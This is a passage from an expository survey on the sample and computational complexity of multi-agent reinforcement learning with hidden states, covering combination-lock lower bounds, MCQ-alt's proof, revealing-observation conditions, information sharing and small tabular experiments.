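*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of hidden states in a combination-lock problem from 2H to four, two good and two bad, by letting the correct action change from step to step. At each step before the last, the learner sees one of two observations with equal probability, whatever actions it has taken. The last observation shows whether it ended in a good state. Half the episodes start in a bad state, so the correct action sequence has an expected reward of ½ and every other sequence has 0. Even to get within ¼ of the best expected reward, the learner must therefore find the whole sequence. Each episode has H−1 actions, so this takes at least on the order of A^(H−1) episodes, where A is the number of actions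 available at each step.

Jin and colleagues then replace one of the two observations with four variants that occur at random. The resulting problem has more observations than states but is just as hard, because good and bad states still look alike. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) obtains polynomial bounds for small groups of agents by assuming that observations carry information about the state.

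Recording the state helps less if the learner can rarely consult the record. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) considers m agents that explore separate copies of one MDP in parallel and combine their data only at the end of each phase. In its combination-lock example with A actions, each phase uncovers at most about log_A(m) more steps of the secret action sequence. Uncovering a 20-step sequence in two phases with four actions therefore requires about a million agents.

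### Why planning and better models do not help

Planning for the lock is trivial, since anyone who knows the secret can enter it. A learner doesn't know the secret, and no amount of computation can extract it from blank observations, so the lock's lower bound doesn't depend on any conjecture about computation. By contrast, the Dec-POMDPs that make planning NEXP-complete are hard even for a planner with a perfect model.

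A good model class doesn't help either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave the learner A^H candidate value functions, one for each possible secret, and guaranteed that one was exactly right. The learner still needs on the order of A^H/ε² episodes.

By contrast, the bound for HOP-V, which sees the states after each episode, grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. This logarithm is about 14 for four actions and ten steps. If the learner sees from the record of states that the first press was wrong, it can discard 262,144 of the 1,048,576 candidates, whereas a failed attempt at the noiseless lock without that record eliminates only one.

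The learner also cannot generalise from near misses, because nine correct presses out of ten give the same reward as none. Knowing that the secret follows some pattern would help, but that is an extra assumption about the problem.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also ruled out random transitions and the need for memory as explanations for the difficulty. The transitions in their lock are deterministic. Each step has its own observation, which is the same in the good and the bad state, so the best policy needs only the current observation.

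### Learning a best response by turns

Banerjee, Lyle and colleagues (2012), in *Sample Bounded Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized POMDPs*, had already analysed MCQ-alt ("Monte Carlo Q alternating"), a learning algorithm for teams that never see the state. One of two agents follows a fixed policy while the other learns a best response, a policy that earns the most given the partner's policy. Then they swap roles. The learner sees its own actions and observations and, during training, the shared reward. It also knows the size of the problem and the maximum reward magnitude, Rmax.

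The learner doesn't try to model the hidden state. For each of its own histories and actions it estimates the average reward and the probability of each next observation. It borrows the idea of a visit threshold from R-MAX:

1. In a history that is not yet known, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. A full-length history contains H−1 actions and observations, which leaves one action to choose. It becomes known when the agent has tried every action there N times.
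3. A shorter history becomes known when every continuation the agent has encountered is known. The agent then computes the value of each action from the average reward and the values of the continuations.
4. In a known history, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value.
5. When the empty history at the start of the episode becomes known, the agent freezes its policy and signals to its partner to start learning.

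Unlike R-MAX, MCQ-alt has no optimism to steer it away from unpromising branches, so it explores all of them. If each agent has k actions, there are O^(H−1)·k^H pairs of a full-length history and a final action. An episode visits only one such pair, so if all of them can occur, a turn takes at least

N · O^(H−1) · k^H

episodes. It usually takes more, because the agent chooses its actions but not its observations and will often return to pairs it has already tried enough.

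### The threshold and its factors

Theorem 3 of the paper says that, with probability at least 1−δ, the estimated values at the start of the episode are within ε of the true best-response values if

N ≥ max(S²O^(H−1), 4/ρ) · (4·Rmax·H·S)² · O^(H+1)/ε² · ln(16·S²·O^H·β/δ).

Here β = k((kO)^H − 1)/(kO − 1) is the number of history-action pairs, counting histories of all lengths. If we write K for S²O^(H−1), the number of hidden cases that may underlie one of the learner's estimates, the formula becomes 16 times the product of the following factors.

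| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Rmax²/ε² | The error of an average shrinks only as 1/√N |
| H² | Errors from H steps add up |
| O² | The errors in the probabilities of O observations add up |
| K | The learner averages over K hidden cases |
| max(K, 4/ρ) | Every case should occur about as often as expected; ρ is the probability of the rarest |
| ln(16·S²·O^H·β/δ) | All the estimates must be accurate at once |

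K is exponential in H because of the partner. A prisoner in the switch riddle who finds the light on cannot tell which of the others turned it on, or what they have seen since. The reward for his next action depends on the hidden state and on his partners' actions, which depend on their own histories. For a single partner with a fixed policy, past actions follow from past observations, so after t steps there are O^t possible histories for each hidden state. In the proof, the cases for predicting the next observation also depend on the states before and after the step and on the partner's newest observation, so there are at most S²O^(H−1) cases.

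*Solving Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs by Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the paper, presents this as a key difference between learning in POMDPs and in Dec-POMDPs. In a POMDP, the single agent has no partner's histories to average over.

The factor 4/ρ can be even larger than K. Suppose two agents in Dec-Tiger, where a tiger is behind one of two doors, listen twice, and each mishears 15% of the time. If the learner hears the tiger on the left both times, the probability that it is on the right is 3%. If it is on the right, the probability that the partner also mishears twice is 2.25%. The probability of both is about 0.07%, so 4/ρ is about 5,900, whereas K is 16 for three steps. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that one may be able to ignore ρ, which is usually unknown, and report that it did not seem to dominate in their test problems.

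### Checking the proof

The sample bound in the proof grows with K, but the number of samples a learner needs need not. As long as the partner's policy stays fixed, each visit to the same history and action produces an independent draw from the same distribution, however many hidden cases contribute to it. Similarly, estimating average income takes no more respondents in a country with a thousand occupations than in one with ten, if the range of incomes is the same.

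We can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the reward plus the best value achievable afterwards. This sum lies between −H·Rmax and H·Rmax. If its average is accurate to within ε/H at every step, the total error is at most ε. This requires about

N = 2H⁴·Rmax²/ε² · ln(2β/δ)

visits. β grows exponentially with H but appears only inside the logarithm, so N is polynomial in H. The partner's unseen histories do not make N exponential after all.

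The proof also has a mistake that makes N too small. The effect of an error in the predicted observations is proportional to the value of the rewards still to come, which the proof bounds by Rmax. With j rewards left, this value can be as large as j·Rmax. The correct sum is therefore Rmax + 2Rmax + … + (H−1)Rmax, which is H/2 times as large as the proof's sum of H−1 terms of size Rmax.

Correcting this multiplies the published threshold N by ((H−1)/2)² for three or more steps. The factor contains H−1 rather than H because the published formula already rounds H−1 up to H. The threshold is unchanged for three steps, four times as large for five, and about 20 times as large for ten. *Pruning for Monte Carlo Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Banerjee, 2013) uses the same bound on future value. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because the direct argument requires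 far fewer visits than even the uncorrected formula provides.

The next table uses the dimensions of Dec-Tiger (two states, two observations and three actions per agent), with Rmax = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = H/10. It leaves out ρ and the correction for future value.

| Steps | Full-length history and action pairs | Published N | N from the direct argument | Episodes, published N | Episodes, direct argument |
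|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 108 | 2.3 × 10⁷ | 15,000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁶ |
| 5 | 3,888 | 5.0 × 10⁸ | 61,000 | 1.9 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 10 | 3.0 × 10⁷ | 8.5 × 10¹¹ | 420,000 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹³ |

The number of episodes remains exponential with the smaller N, because MCQ-alt still has to visit every full-length history.

Banerjee's 2013 algorithm reduces this work by collecting the samples in H+1 passes and dropping actions that already look clearly worse. It keeps the same guarantee and used up to 91% fewer episodes in his tests. With three actions and two observations, however, one extra step multiplies the number of full-length pairs by six, so this elevenfold reduction offsets the growth from little more than one extra step.

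### Enough samples and necessary samples

Banerjee and colleagues describe their main contribution as showing that sample complexity could grow exponentially with the horizon. Their theorem gives a number of visits that is enough for MCQ-alt, but they note that this rate is sufficient, not necessary. MCQ-alt might succeed with fewer visits, and another algorithm might need only a polynomial number. The lock shows that some problems do require exponentially many samples, because its bound applies to every algorithm.

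MCQ-alt's stopping rule requires exponentially many episodes whenever exponentially many histories can occur, but this doesn't show that the problem itself requires that many. For example, if two agents with three actions each could see the state in a two-state problem, R-MAX would need a table of 18 pairs of a state and a joint action. Over ten steps, MCQ-alt could still treat up to 30 million history-action pairs as separate cases.

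The lock's bound shows that some problems in the class are exponentially hard, but not how many of the problems people care about resemble them. A task that gives some sign of progress along the way may be much easier.

The two results also differ in which quantities they raise to a power that grows with H. The total in Banerjee and colleagues' analysis grows as H³·k^H·O^(3H−1), while the lower bound from the lock is only A^H. A simple but computationally infeasible method shows that powers of O are unnecessary. The team chooses every joint action at random and records everyone's actions and observations. An episode then agrees with any given deterministic joint policy with probability 1/A^H, and the episodes that agree are a fair sample of what that policy would earn. If rewards are between 0 and 1, about A^H·H²·ln(M/δ)/ε² episodes are therefore enough to evaluate M joint policies at once.

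The team can limit the M policies to the best joint policy for each model in a fine grid over all possible models with S states. This makes ln M polynomial in the number of states, joint actions and joint observations. The whole method then needs A^H times a polynomial number of episodes, so when the state is hidden, the factor A^H is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, up to that polynomial.

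### What alternating best responses can miss

MCQ-alt's guarantee concerns the best response to one particular partner. According to the longer version of the paper, sufficiently accurate best responses lead the agents to a locally optimal Nash equilibrium, which can have a much lower value than the best joint policy.

A two-agent lock shows how large the difference can be. Each agent has two buttons and ten steps, and the lock opens only if both enter their own secret sequences. If the partner's fixed sequence is wrong, the learner earns 0 whatever it does, so every policy is a best response. The learner then fixes an arbitrary policy, and the partner takes its turn to learn. The partner's initial sequence and the learner's arbitrary one each have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, so both agents can satisfy the theorem exactly without ever opening the lock.

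This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the lower bound. With blank observations, the number of episodes per turn grows as k^H times a polynomial, while finding the best joint policy requires on the order of k^(2H) episodes. The first number is smaller for long locks, which is possible only because a best response is easier to find than the best joint policy.

The outcome therefore depends on the partner's initial policy. Banerjee and colleagues found that random initial policies led to unpredictably poor results. They instead had both agents first learn simultaneously while ignoring their observations, and used the resulting policies as the starting point.

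### The same lock with the states recorded

The noisy lock meets all five assumptions of the theorem for Adapted R-MAX if a simulator records its states. Zhang and colleagues' polynomial bound, with the repair to the treatment of unknown pairs, therefore covers the same problem that requires exponentially many samples when the states are hidden. The agents see equally little when they act in both cases, and the only difference is whether the learner's training record includes the states.

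Lee and colleagues make the same comparison for one agent. In a POMDP, the learner is never told which observations belong to which states, while in their setting it is told after each episode. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) makes the same assumption to avoid another hardness result, for problems in which a few hidden states generate complicated observations.

For short episodes, a polynomial bound can be larger than an exponential one. The table compares the formula for Lee and colleagues' algorithm HOP-B with the lower bound for hidden states, both without constants, for the noisy lock with four actions and ε = 0.1.

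| Steps | HOP-B, states revealed after each episode | Lower bound, states hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 30 | 4.4 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The formulas cross at about 14 steps. Below that, they show no benefit from recording the states, although a learner with the record fails at most 30 times in the noiseless ten-step lock.

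## Proofs that rely on informative observations or shared information

The combination lock is hard because its observations look the same in good and bad states. Polynomial bounds are possible if observations differ enough between states. If the agents also share some of their observations, planning gets easier. In the results below, the learner never observes the state, even in training, but most of them let it pool all agents' observations and actions.

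### How much an observation reveals

The observation probabilities form a matrix with a column for each state and a row for each joint observation. Multiplying this matrix by a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, gives the probability of each joint observation. In their 2022 paper on partially observable Markov games, Liu and colleagues call a game α-weakly revealing if the matrix's smallest singular value is at least α at every step, for some α above 0. Two beliefs a distance d apart then give observation probabilities at least αd apart, because the smallest singular value is the least factor by which the matrix can scale the distance between two beliefs. When the smallest singular value is 0, as in the lock, two different beliefs can give exactly the same observation probabilities.

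Take two states, a tiger behind the left door or behind the right one, and a sensor that is right 85% of the time.

| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reports left | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Sensor reports right | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Going from certainty about the left door to certainty about the right one changes each state's probability by 1 and each report's probability by 0.7, so α = 0.7. In general, a sensor with accuracy p has α = 2p − 1. A sensor that is right 51% of the time has α = 0.02, and a coin toss has α = 0. The best bounds grow as 1/α², which is about 2 when α = 0.7 and 2,500 when α = 0.02.

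Only the joint observations have to be revealing. If one agent has the 85% sensor and its partner sees nothing, α is still 0.7. This condition is much weaker than requiring each agent's own observations to be revealing.

The singular value α is an imperfect measure of information because it can fall when a sensor is added. A second agent with its own 85% sensor leaves α at exactly 0.7, and a third lowers it to 0.63, although an extra report can't make the tiger harder to find. α falls because the ordinary (Euclidean) distance shrinks when the probability is spread over more outcomes. Adding up absolute differences instead gives 0.7, 0.7 and 0.88 for one, two and three sensors.

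A problem with more states than joint observations always has α = 0. The switch riddle, for example, has 24 states but only six possible joint observations, which show who is in the room and whether the light is on. For such problems, Liu and colleagues use a multi-step condition, which considers m consecutive observations and the actions between them. The riddle satisfies it with m = 3 if the reward counts as an observation. Announcing today shows whether all three prisoners have visited, and waiting a day before announcing shows whether tomorrow's visitor was the only one missing. Together, these tests distinguish every possible visiting record.

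A large α does not by itself guarantee a small sample complexity. Liu and colleagues show that we can rewrite any partially observable Markov game so that each player's current observation contains its whole history. The joint observation can then serve as the state, and α = 1. But the rewritten game may have (AO)^H states, where O is now the number of joint observations, so a bound that is polynomial in S becomes exponential in H.

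### Keeping every plausible model

R-MAX counts how often it has tried each action in each state, which is impossible for a learner that never sees the state. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OMLE-Equilibrium (OMLE stands for "optimistic maximum likelihood estimation"), keeps a set of models instead.

1. The learner starts with all models that have S states and satisfy the revealing condition for a given α.
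2. For each agent and each deterministic joint policy, it finds the highest value that any model in the set gives.
3. It puts these values in a payoff table, as if the agents were choosing whole policies in a one-shot game, and computes an equilibrium of that game.
4. The agents play the equilibrium for one episode, and the learner records their joint observations and actions.
5. For each model, the learner computes the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of all the recorded observations given the actions. It discards every model that falls more than β below the best one and returns to step 2.

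After K episodes it returns one of the K joint policies, picked at random. The margin is

β = c·[H(S²A + SO)·ln(SAOHK) + ln(K/δ)]

for some constant c. It has to be wide enough that the true model almost certainly stays in the set.

For example, suppose that a single player with three actions gets two reports from the 85% sensor in each episode while the tiger stays where it is. The reports agree in 74.5% of episodes on average, compared with 50.02% for a 51% sensor. If 74 of the first 100 pairs agree, the data are about 160,000 times more likely under the 85% model, and most people would reject the 51% model. OMLE-Equilibrium keeps it for nearly all of a 3,000-episode run, because the log-likelihoods differ by only 12 after these 100 episodes, while β is about 370 with c = 1 and δ = 0.05.

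The proof resembles the one for R-MAX. As long as the true model is in the set, no entry in the payoff table is too low. If an agent could gain by deviating from the equilibrium, the table must therefore overstate the value of the joint policy being played by at least that gain. Some model in the set must then mispredict what this joint policy will lead to, so playing it produces observations that count against that model. These observations play the same role in the proof as visits to unknown pairs in R-MAX, which an overvalued policy has to make and which can happen only a limited number of times.

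This is where the revealing condition comes in. A model could be wrong about the hidden transitions and still fit all observations so far. Because α is above 0, errors about hidden states leave a trace in the observations, so a model that fits the past can't go on being badly wrong about new policies. Liu and colleagues bound the total regret over K episodes by

(S²AO/α²)·√(K(S²A + SO)),

times a polynomial in H and logarithmic factors. For an average shortfall of ε this means about S⁴A²O²(S²A + SO)/(α⁴ε²) episodes, again without the powers of H. A and O are both products over the agents, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of agents. Liu and colleagues call this the curse of multi-player.

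The bound also assumes that the learner can carry out steps 2 and 3. In the riddle, the payoff table has 4^3276 entries. Computing each entry requires a search through a continuous set of models, and the learner must then solve the resulting game. Liu and colleagues state that the algorithm is computationally inefficient.

These results guarantee only an equilibrium, which for a team may be far from the best joint policy. But because all members of a team share one payoff table, its highest entry is always an equilibrium. If step 3 always picks that entry, the same proof bounds the shortfall from the best decentralised joint policy.

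### What a weak sensor must cost

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, give a better upper bound for a single agent, about

S²OA(1 + SA/O)·H³ / (α²ε²)

episodes if the total reward is at most 1. For the tiger with three actions, three steps and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 530,000 episodes with the 85% sensor and 650 million with the 51% sensor, before constants and logarithms. Their definition of α uses a different distance, but it gives the same values for these two sensors.

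They also proved that on some problems any algorithm needs at least on the order of

min{ S√O·AH/(α²ε²), S·A^(H/2)·H/ε² }

episodes. The first term settles the dependence on α, since earlier lower bounds had only 1/α. The second is there because a learner can always ignore a nearly useless sensor and try action sequences blindly, as it would with the lock.

The terms α² and ε² multiply because the learner cannot deal with the two difficulties separately. In the hard problem, one particular choice leads to a good hidden state with probability of only about ε, and the observations there differ from those in the bad state by only about α. The choice therefore shifts the observation frequencies by about αε, which takes on the order of 1/(αε)² samples to detect. The √O arises because the learner does not know which observations become more common. The same difficulty arises in testing whether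 a die with O faces is fair, which takes on the order of √O rolls for a given degree of bias.

For problems that only satisfy the m-step condition, the lower bound contains A^(m−1), because the learner may have to find the action sequence that reveals the state. Regret can grow as √K with one-step revealing observations, but Chen and colleagues proved that when m is two or more, it must grow at least as fast as K^(2/3) on some problems, unless it is allowed to depend exponentially on H. Over a million episodes, √K is 1,000 and K^(2/3) is 10,000. The actions that reveal the state may differ from those that earn reward, in which case the learner has to give up reward to get information. In the riddle, for example, a prisoner can test whether everyone has visited only by announcing that they have, which loses the team a point if it is false.

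### Opponents

Revealing joint observations help much less if the learner controls only one of the players. Liu and colleagues constructed a zero-sum game with α = 1 in which the learner needs exponentially many episodes to reach the value of the game, even though it knows the opponent's fixed policy. In some states, the opponent observes a clue that lets it win at the end. The learner should avoid these states, but only the opponent's observations show which they are, so the learner faces another combination lock.

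If the players can watch a replay of each episode from every player's viewpoint, as in many video games, the learner's regret against the value of the game falls to the order of √K. Replays are not enough under the multi-step condition, however. In another game, the state is revealed only after the opponent takes a particular action, and the opponent never takes it.

These results compare the learner with the value of the game. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) uses a more demanding comparison for opponents who adapt. Suppose a self-driving car always gives way, and other drivers learn to cut in front of it. Ordinary regret measures how much better a different policy would have done among drivers who already cut in, while policy regret measures how much better it would have done if drivers had adapted to that policy from the start.

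Arora assumes that the opponent reacts only to the learner's policies from the last few episodes, and that small changes in policy cause small changes in the reaction. Arora also assumes that the learner's own observations over a short window are revealing no matter what the opponent does, which rules out games in which the opponent can withhold the revealing action. The algorithm again keeps all models whose likelihood is close to the highest, but it changes its policy rarely because the opponent needs several episodes to settle after each change. It plans to keep each policy twice as long as the one before, and drops a policy early if the data contradict the model used to choose it. Arora shows that a fixed schedule without this check can leave the learner with a bad policy for a constant fraction of the run.

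The policy regret grows as √(dK), times H and other factors, and Arora proved that no algorithm can improve on the dependence on K and d. Here d measures how many times a model that fits the old policies can mispredict the results of new ones. In the tabular case, d is about H·S²A·O^w plus a term for the opponent's behaviour, where O counts joint observations and w is the length of the revealing window. For ten states, ten steps, a two-step window, and two actions and five observations per player, d is about 2.5 million, so the guarantee is vacuous for at least the first 2.5 million episodes. The planning step searches over all policies and all plausible models at once.

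### Knowing the state without knowing the partner

The theorems so far bound the number of samples but not the amount of computation. For a single agent, informative observations also help with planning if they satisfy observability, a condition that Cai and colleagues assumed for training with privileged information. Observability is the revealing condition with distances measured by absolute differences, and its constant is γ instead of α. Under this condition, recent observations largely determine the agent's belief, so the agent can forget older ones with little loss.

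When several agents observe different things, informative observations alone don't make equilibria tractable to compute. Liu and Zhang (2023) proved in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* that computing even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if joint observations are informative but the agents share nothing, or if the agents share information but the observations are uninformative.

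In Dec-Tiger, an agent can be nearly sure of the state but much less sure of what its partner has observed. Suppose each of two agents listens twice and hears correctly 85% of the time. An agent that hears the tiger on the left both times is 97% sure that the tiger is there, but only 70% sure that its partner also heard "left" twice. There is a 26% chance that the partner heard one report for each side and a 4% chance that it heard "right" twice. To coordinate, the agent needs to predict its partner's action, which depends on what the partner heard and on the partner's policy. More listening makes each agent surer of the tiger's position, but the number of histories the partner might have had doubles with every report.

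In Dec-Tiger the agents could calculate these probabilities in advance. The riddle is harder because the meaning of the light depends on the prisoners' past policies, so a planner can't evaluate a policy for day six until it has chosen the policies for days one to five.

### What sharing makes possible

Liu and Zhang divide what each agent knows into common information, which all agents have, and private information. They consider five arrangements from control theory.

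| Arrangement | Common information | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| One-step delay | All actions and observations up to the previous step | Each agent's newest observation |
| One-way delay, two agents | All past actions, agent 1's observations, and agent 2's up to the previous step | Agent 2's newest observation |
| Only agent 1 affects the state | Agent 1's actions and observations, and agent 2's observations after d steps | Agent 2's last d observations |
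| No agent affects the state | All observations after d steps | Each agent's last d observations |
| Full sharing | Everything | Nothing |

Every agent can use the common information to compute the same belief about the state and the others' private information. In all five arrangements, this common belief does not depend on the agents' earlier policies. For example, suppose that in Dec-Tiger with a one-step delay, the shared record contains three reports of "left" and one of "right" since the doors last closed. The probability that the tiger is on the left is then 97%, whatever plan led the agents to listen.

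Planning can therefore work backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary Markov game. The common information serves as the state, and instead of an action, each agent gets a prescription, which is a table that assigns an action to each piece of private information the agent might have. In Dec-Tiger, with two possible sounds and three actions, each agent has nine possible prescriptions, which makes 81 pairs. Without sharing, an agent could have heard any of 16 sequences after four sounds, and there are about 43 million ways to assign actions to those sequences.

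In the riddle, sharing information with a one-day delay would remove the difficulty. Each visitor would know who had been in the room on all earlier days, so the team could earn 20/27 without using the light or agreeing on a code.

Sharing alone is not enough, because the common record keeps growing. If agents remember everything they did and saw, the number of combinations of common and private information at step h is at least (AO)^(h−1), where O is again the number of joint observations. Liu and Zhang keep only the most recent part of the common record, and observability ensures that the resulting belief is close to the true one on average. They don't require it to be close after every history, since in some problems that would need a record of exponential size.

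The learner also has to learn the model from samples without trying every prescription, because there are exponentially many. It separately estimates how likely each piece of private information is and what follows each action, then combines the two estimates to evaluate any prescription.

For teams the result has a further limitation. Liu and Zhang's general algorithm finds an equilibrium, and finding the best pair of prescriptions at even one step is NP-hard for two agents. They give three kinds of structure that make it tractable:

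- Only one agent at a time affects the state, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent.
- The agents form a hierarchy in which each knows everything that those below it know.
- The state, the observations and the reward all split into independent parts, one per agent.

All the arrangements in the table except one-step delay meet one of the first two conditions. Dec-Tiger with a one-step delay meets none of the three, although a computer can try all 81 pairs. In Liu and Zhang's tests on Dec-Tiger, their method scored 13.06 over three steps and 37.72 over seven, while two earlier methods based on common information scored below zero at both lengths.

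### Quasi-polynomial in numbers

Liu and Zhang's algorithm needs a number of samples and computing steps of at most

(AO)^(C·γ⁻⁴·log(SHO/(γε)))·log(1/δ),

where C is an unspecified constant. The bound is quasi-polynomial because its exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. The next table applies it to Dec-Tiger's two states, nine joint actions and four joint observations, with γ = 0.7, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, and leaves out the factor for δ.

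| Steps | Fewest common and private histories at the last step | Quasi-polynomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁴ | 10⁴⁶ |
| 100 | 10¹⁵⁴ | 10⁶¹ |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁵⁵⁵ | 10⁷⁵ |

The bound improves on exponential growth but is still too large to be useful at these sizes. For fixed A, O and γ, it is polynomial in H, with an exponent of about 15. A weaker sensor has a much larger effect; with γ = 0.02 and 100 steps, the exponent on AO is about 80 million. Liu and Zhang leave open whether some combination of sharing and observability allows truly polynomial bounds. For a single agent with observability alone, standard assumptions in complexity theory rule out polynomial-time algorithms.

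### Reading the cost from a diagram

The five arrangements are special cases of what control theorists call an information structure, which describes which earlier events affect each later one. In *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning*, Altabaa and Yang (2024) draw it as a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They then look for the smallest set of variables, hidden or visible, that separates past observations from future ones. If the values of these variables were known, the rest of the past would not help predict future observations. The number of combinations of values these variables can take is the central quantity in their sample bound.

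For a Dec-POMDP, the separating set is just the hidden state. The approach is more useful when nobody has specified a state. If a light shows the position of a switch one step earlier, the separating set is the last switch position, which has two possible values. With a ten-step delay, the set contains the last ten positions, which have 1,024 possible combinations. The diagram shows this difference before anyone collects a sample.

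Altabaa and Yang separate the information agents have when they act from the information the learner has in training, so their framework can also describe centralised training. If a condition similar to weak revealing holds, their algorithm finds a near-optimal joint policy for teams and an approximate equilibrium for games. Liu and Zhang point out that the algorithm relies on computations that are intractable in general.

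### Agents that learn alone

All the team bounds so far grow exponentially with the number of agents. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) avoids this growth without information sharing by limiting how the agents can affect one another. Each agent has its own hidden state, which only its own actions change, and it receives observations only of that state. The agents interact through their rewards, as transmitters do when they compete for a radio channel. The game must also be a Markov potential game, a class that includes every team with a shared reward.

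Under these conditions, one agent's actions cannot affect what another observes. This removes the problem of inconsistent beliefs, since no agent has to interpret signals from the others. These conditions also exclude the switch riddle and any other task in which agents communicate through the environment.

Each agent remembers only its last m observations and the actions between them. It plays many episodes with some random exploration, estimates from its own records what follows each short history, and shifts its policy slightly towards the actions that look best. All agents do this simultaneously for many rounds. With high probability, at least one of the resulting joint policies is an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the sample-complexity bound grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

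The short memory works because of an assumption called filter stability, under which each new action and observation multiplies the difference between any two beliefs by at most 1−ρ. The error in a policy's value is then at most 4H²(1−ρ)^(m−1). With H = 100 steps and ρ = 0.5, a memory of m = 20 steps keeps the error below 0.1.

Filter stability holds when states mix quickly and observations are sufficiently noisy, whereas the revealing condition requires informative observations. Jordan and Kamgarpour also require every observation to have some minimum positive probability in every state, which a perfect sensor violates. They suggest adding noise to the observations if necessary. They also assume that the learning agents visit, often enough, the short histories that matter for a best response, and they say that identifying games where this holds remains an open problem.

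The bound is again quasi-polynomial. For two agents with two actions and two observations each, a 20-step memory, 100-step episodes, ε = 0.1 and a minimum observation probability of 0.15, the formula gives more than 10¹⁰⁰ episodes for each round, even with the most favourable visiting pattern and a constant of 1. As in V-learning, a team may end up at an equilibrium much worse than the best joint policy.

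### The results side by side

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and, in the polynomial bounds, powers of H. Except in the last row, A and O are the numbers of joint actions and joint observations.

| Result | Assumption about the hidden state | What the learner finds | Sample cost | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions, all policies evaluated at once | None | Best joint policy | A^H times a polynomial | Search over all joint policies |
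| Chen and colleagues, one step | Each observation is revealing | Best policy for one agent | At most S²OA/(α²ε²) if O ≥ SA; at least S√O·A/(α²ε²) | No efficient method known |
| Chen and colleagues, m steps | Sequences of m observations are revealing | Best policy for one agent | At most S²OA^m/(α²ε²) if O ≥ SA; at least (S^1.5 + SA)·√O·A^(m−1)/(α²ε²) | No efficient method known |
| Liu and colleagues | Joint observations are revealing | Equilibrium | S⁴A²O²(S²A + SO)/(α⁴ε²) | Payoff table over all joint policies |
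| Arora | The learner's own observations are revealing; the opponent adapts smoothly | Low policy regret | Regret of order √(dK) | Search over all policies and models |
| Altabaa and Yang | Known information structure and a condition like weak revealing | Best joint policy for teams, equilibrium for games | Depends on the number of values of the separating variables | Intractable in general |
| Liu and Zhang | Joint observations are informative; agents share information | Equilibrium; best joint policy with extra structure | (AO)^(C·γ⁻⁴·log(SHO/(γε))) | Quasi-polynomial |
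| Jordan and Kamgarpour | Separate states, a potential game, filter stability, noisy observations | Nash equilibrium | Quasi-polynomial, and polynomial in the number of agents | Quasi-polynomial |

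## Experiments with exact tables on small problems

Many of the algorithms with the best guarantees for hidden states need too much computation to run. R-MAX and MCQ-alt can run much as their proofs describe them if the problem is small enough for a table with an entry for every state or history. On such problems a planner can compute the best achievable value, so experimenters can measure exactly how far a learner falls short of it and see which part of an algorithm most affects its performance.

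### Team games with a visible state

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, Bab and Brafman (2008) compared three algorithms on small grids where all agents see the state and each other's actions. Each agent can move in four directions or stand still, so two agents have 25 joint actions.

- **FriendQ** applies Q-learning to joint actions. Each agent usually plays its part of the joint action that looks best, and sometimes tries a random action of its own.
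- **OAL** (optimal adaptive learning) estimates a model. To agree on one of several equally good joint actions, each agent responds to a random sample of the team's recent play.
- **R-MAX** runs as identical copies with a shared ordering of joint actions.

R-MAX treated a pair as known after 50, 100, 200 or sometimes 300 visits, far fewer than the theorem requires. Bab and Brafman also didn't give it the highest possible reward, so it used twice the highest reward seen so far.

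In the first game, each of two agents has to reach its own goal cell, and the team gets a reward of 48 when both are there. The game has 71 states, and the best plans take four steps, for an average reward of 12 per step. In the second game, two agents move an object that is too heavy for one to move alone. Taking it to the nearer corner gives a reward of 27 after three steps, or 9 per step, and taking it to the farther corner gives 80 after eight steps, or 10 per step. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended with an optimal policy when moves always succeed.

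| Algorithm | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| FriendQ, no coordination | 62 | not reported |
| FriendQ, shared ordering for the best joint action | 49 | 0 |
| FriendQ, agents also explore together | 100 | 100 |
| OAL, fixed chance of exploring at each step | 26 | 0 |
| OAL, exploration weighted by estimated value | 49 | 1 |
| Model-based Q-learning, agents explore separately | 1 | not reported |
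| R-MAX | 100 | 100 |

(The "fixed chance" is the same for all actions, but it shrinks over time.)

In the second game, random exploration usually finds the nearer corner first. Both agents then mostly repeat that plan, and they can discover the farther corner only if they explore at the same time, which may almost never happen. For example, if each agent independently explores with probability 1/t at step t, each explores infinitely often, but the expected number of steps on which both explore is only about 1.6, even if the run never ends.

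FriendQ, which uses neither a model nor optimism, always succeeded once the agents explored together, while model-based Q-learning almost always failed. Coordinated exploration therefore explains R-MAX's success rate better than its use of a model does. R-MAX was faster, however, finding the optimum in the first game within a million rounds, while one version of FriendQ with coordinated exploration took seven million.

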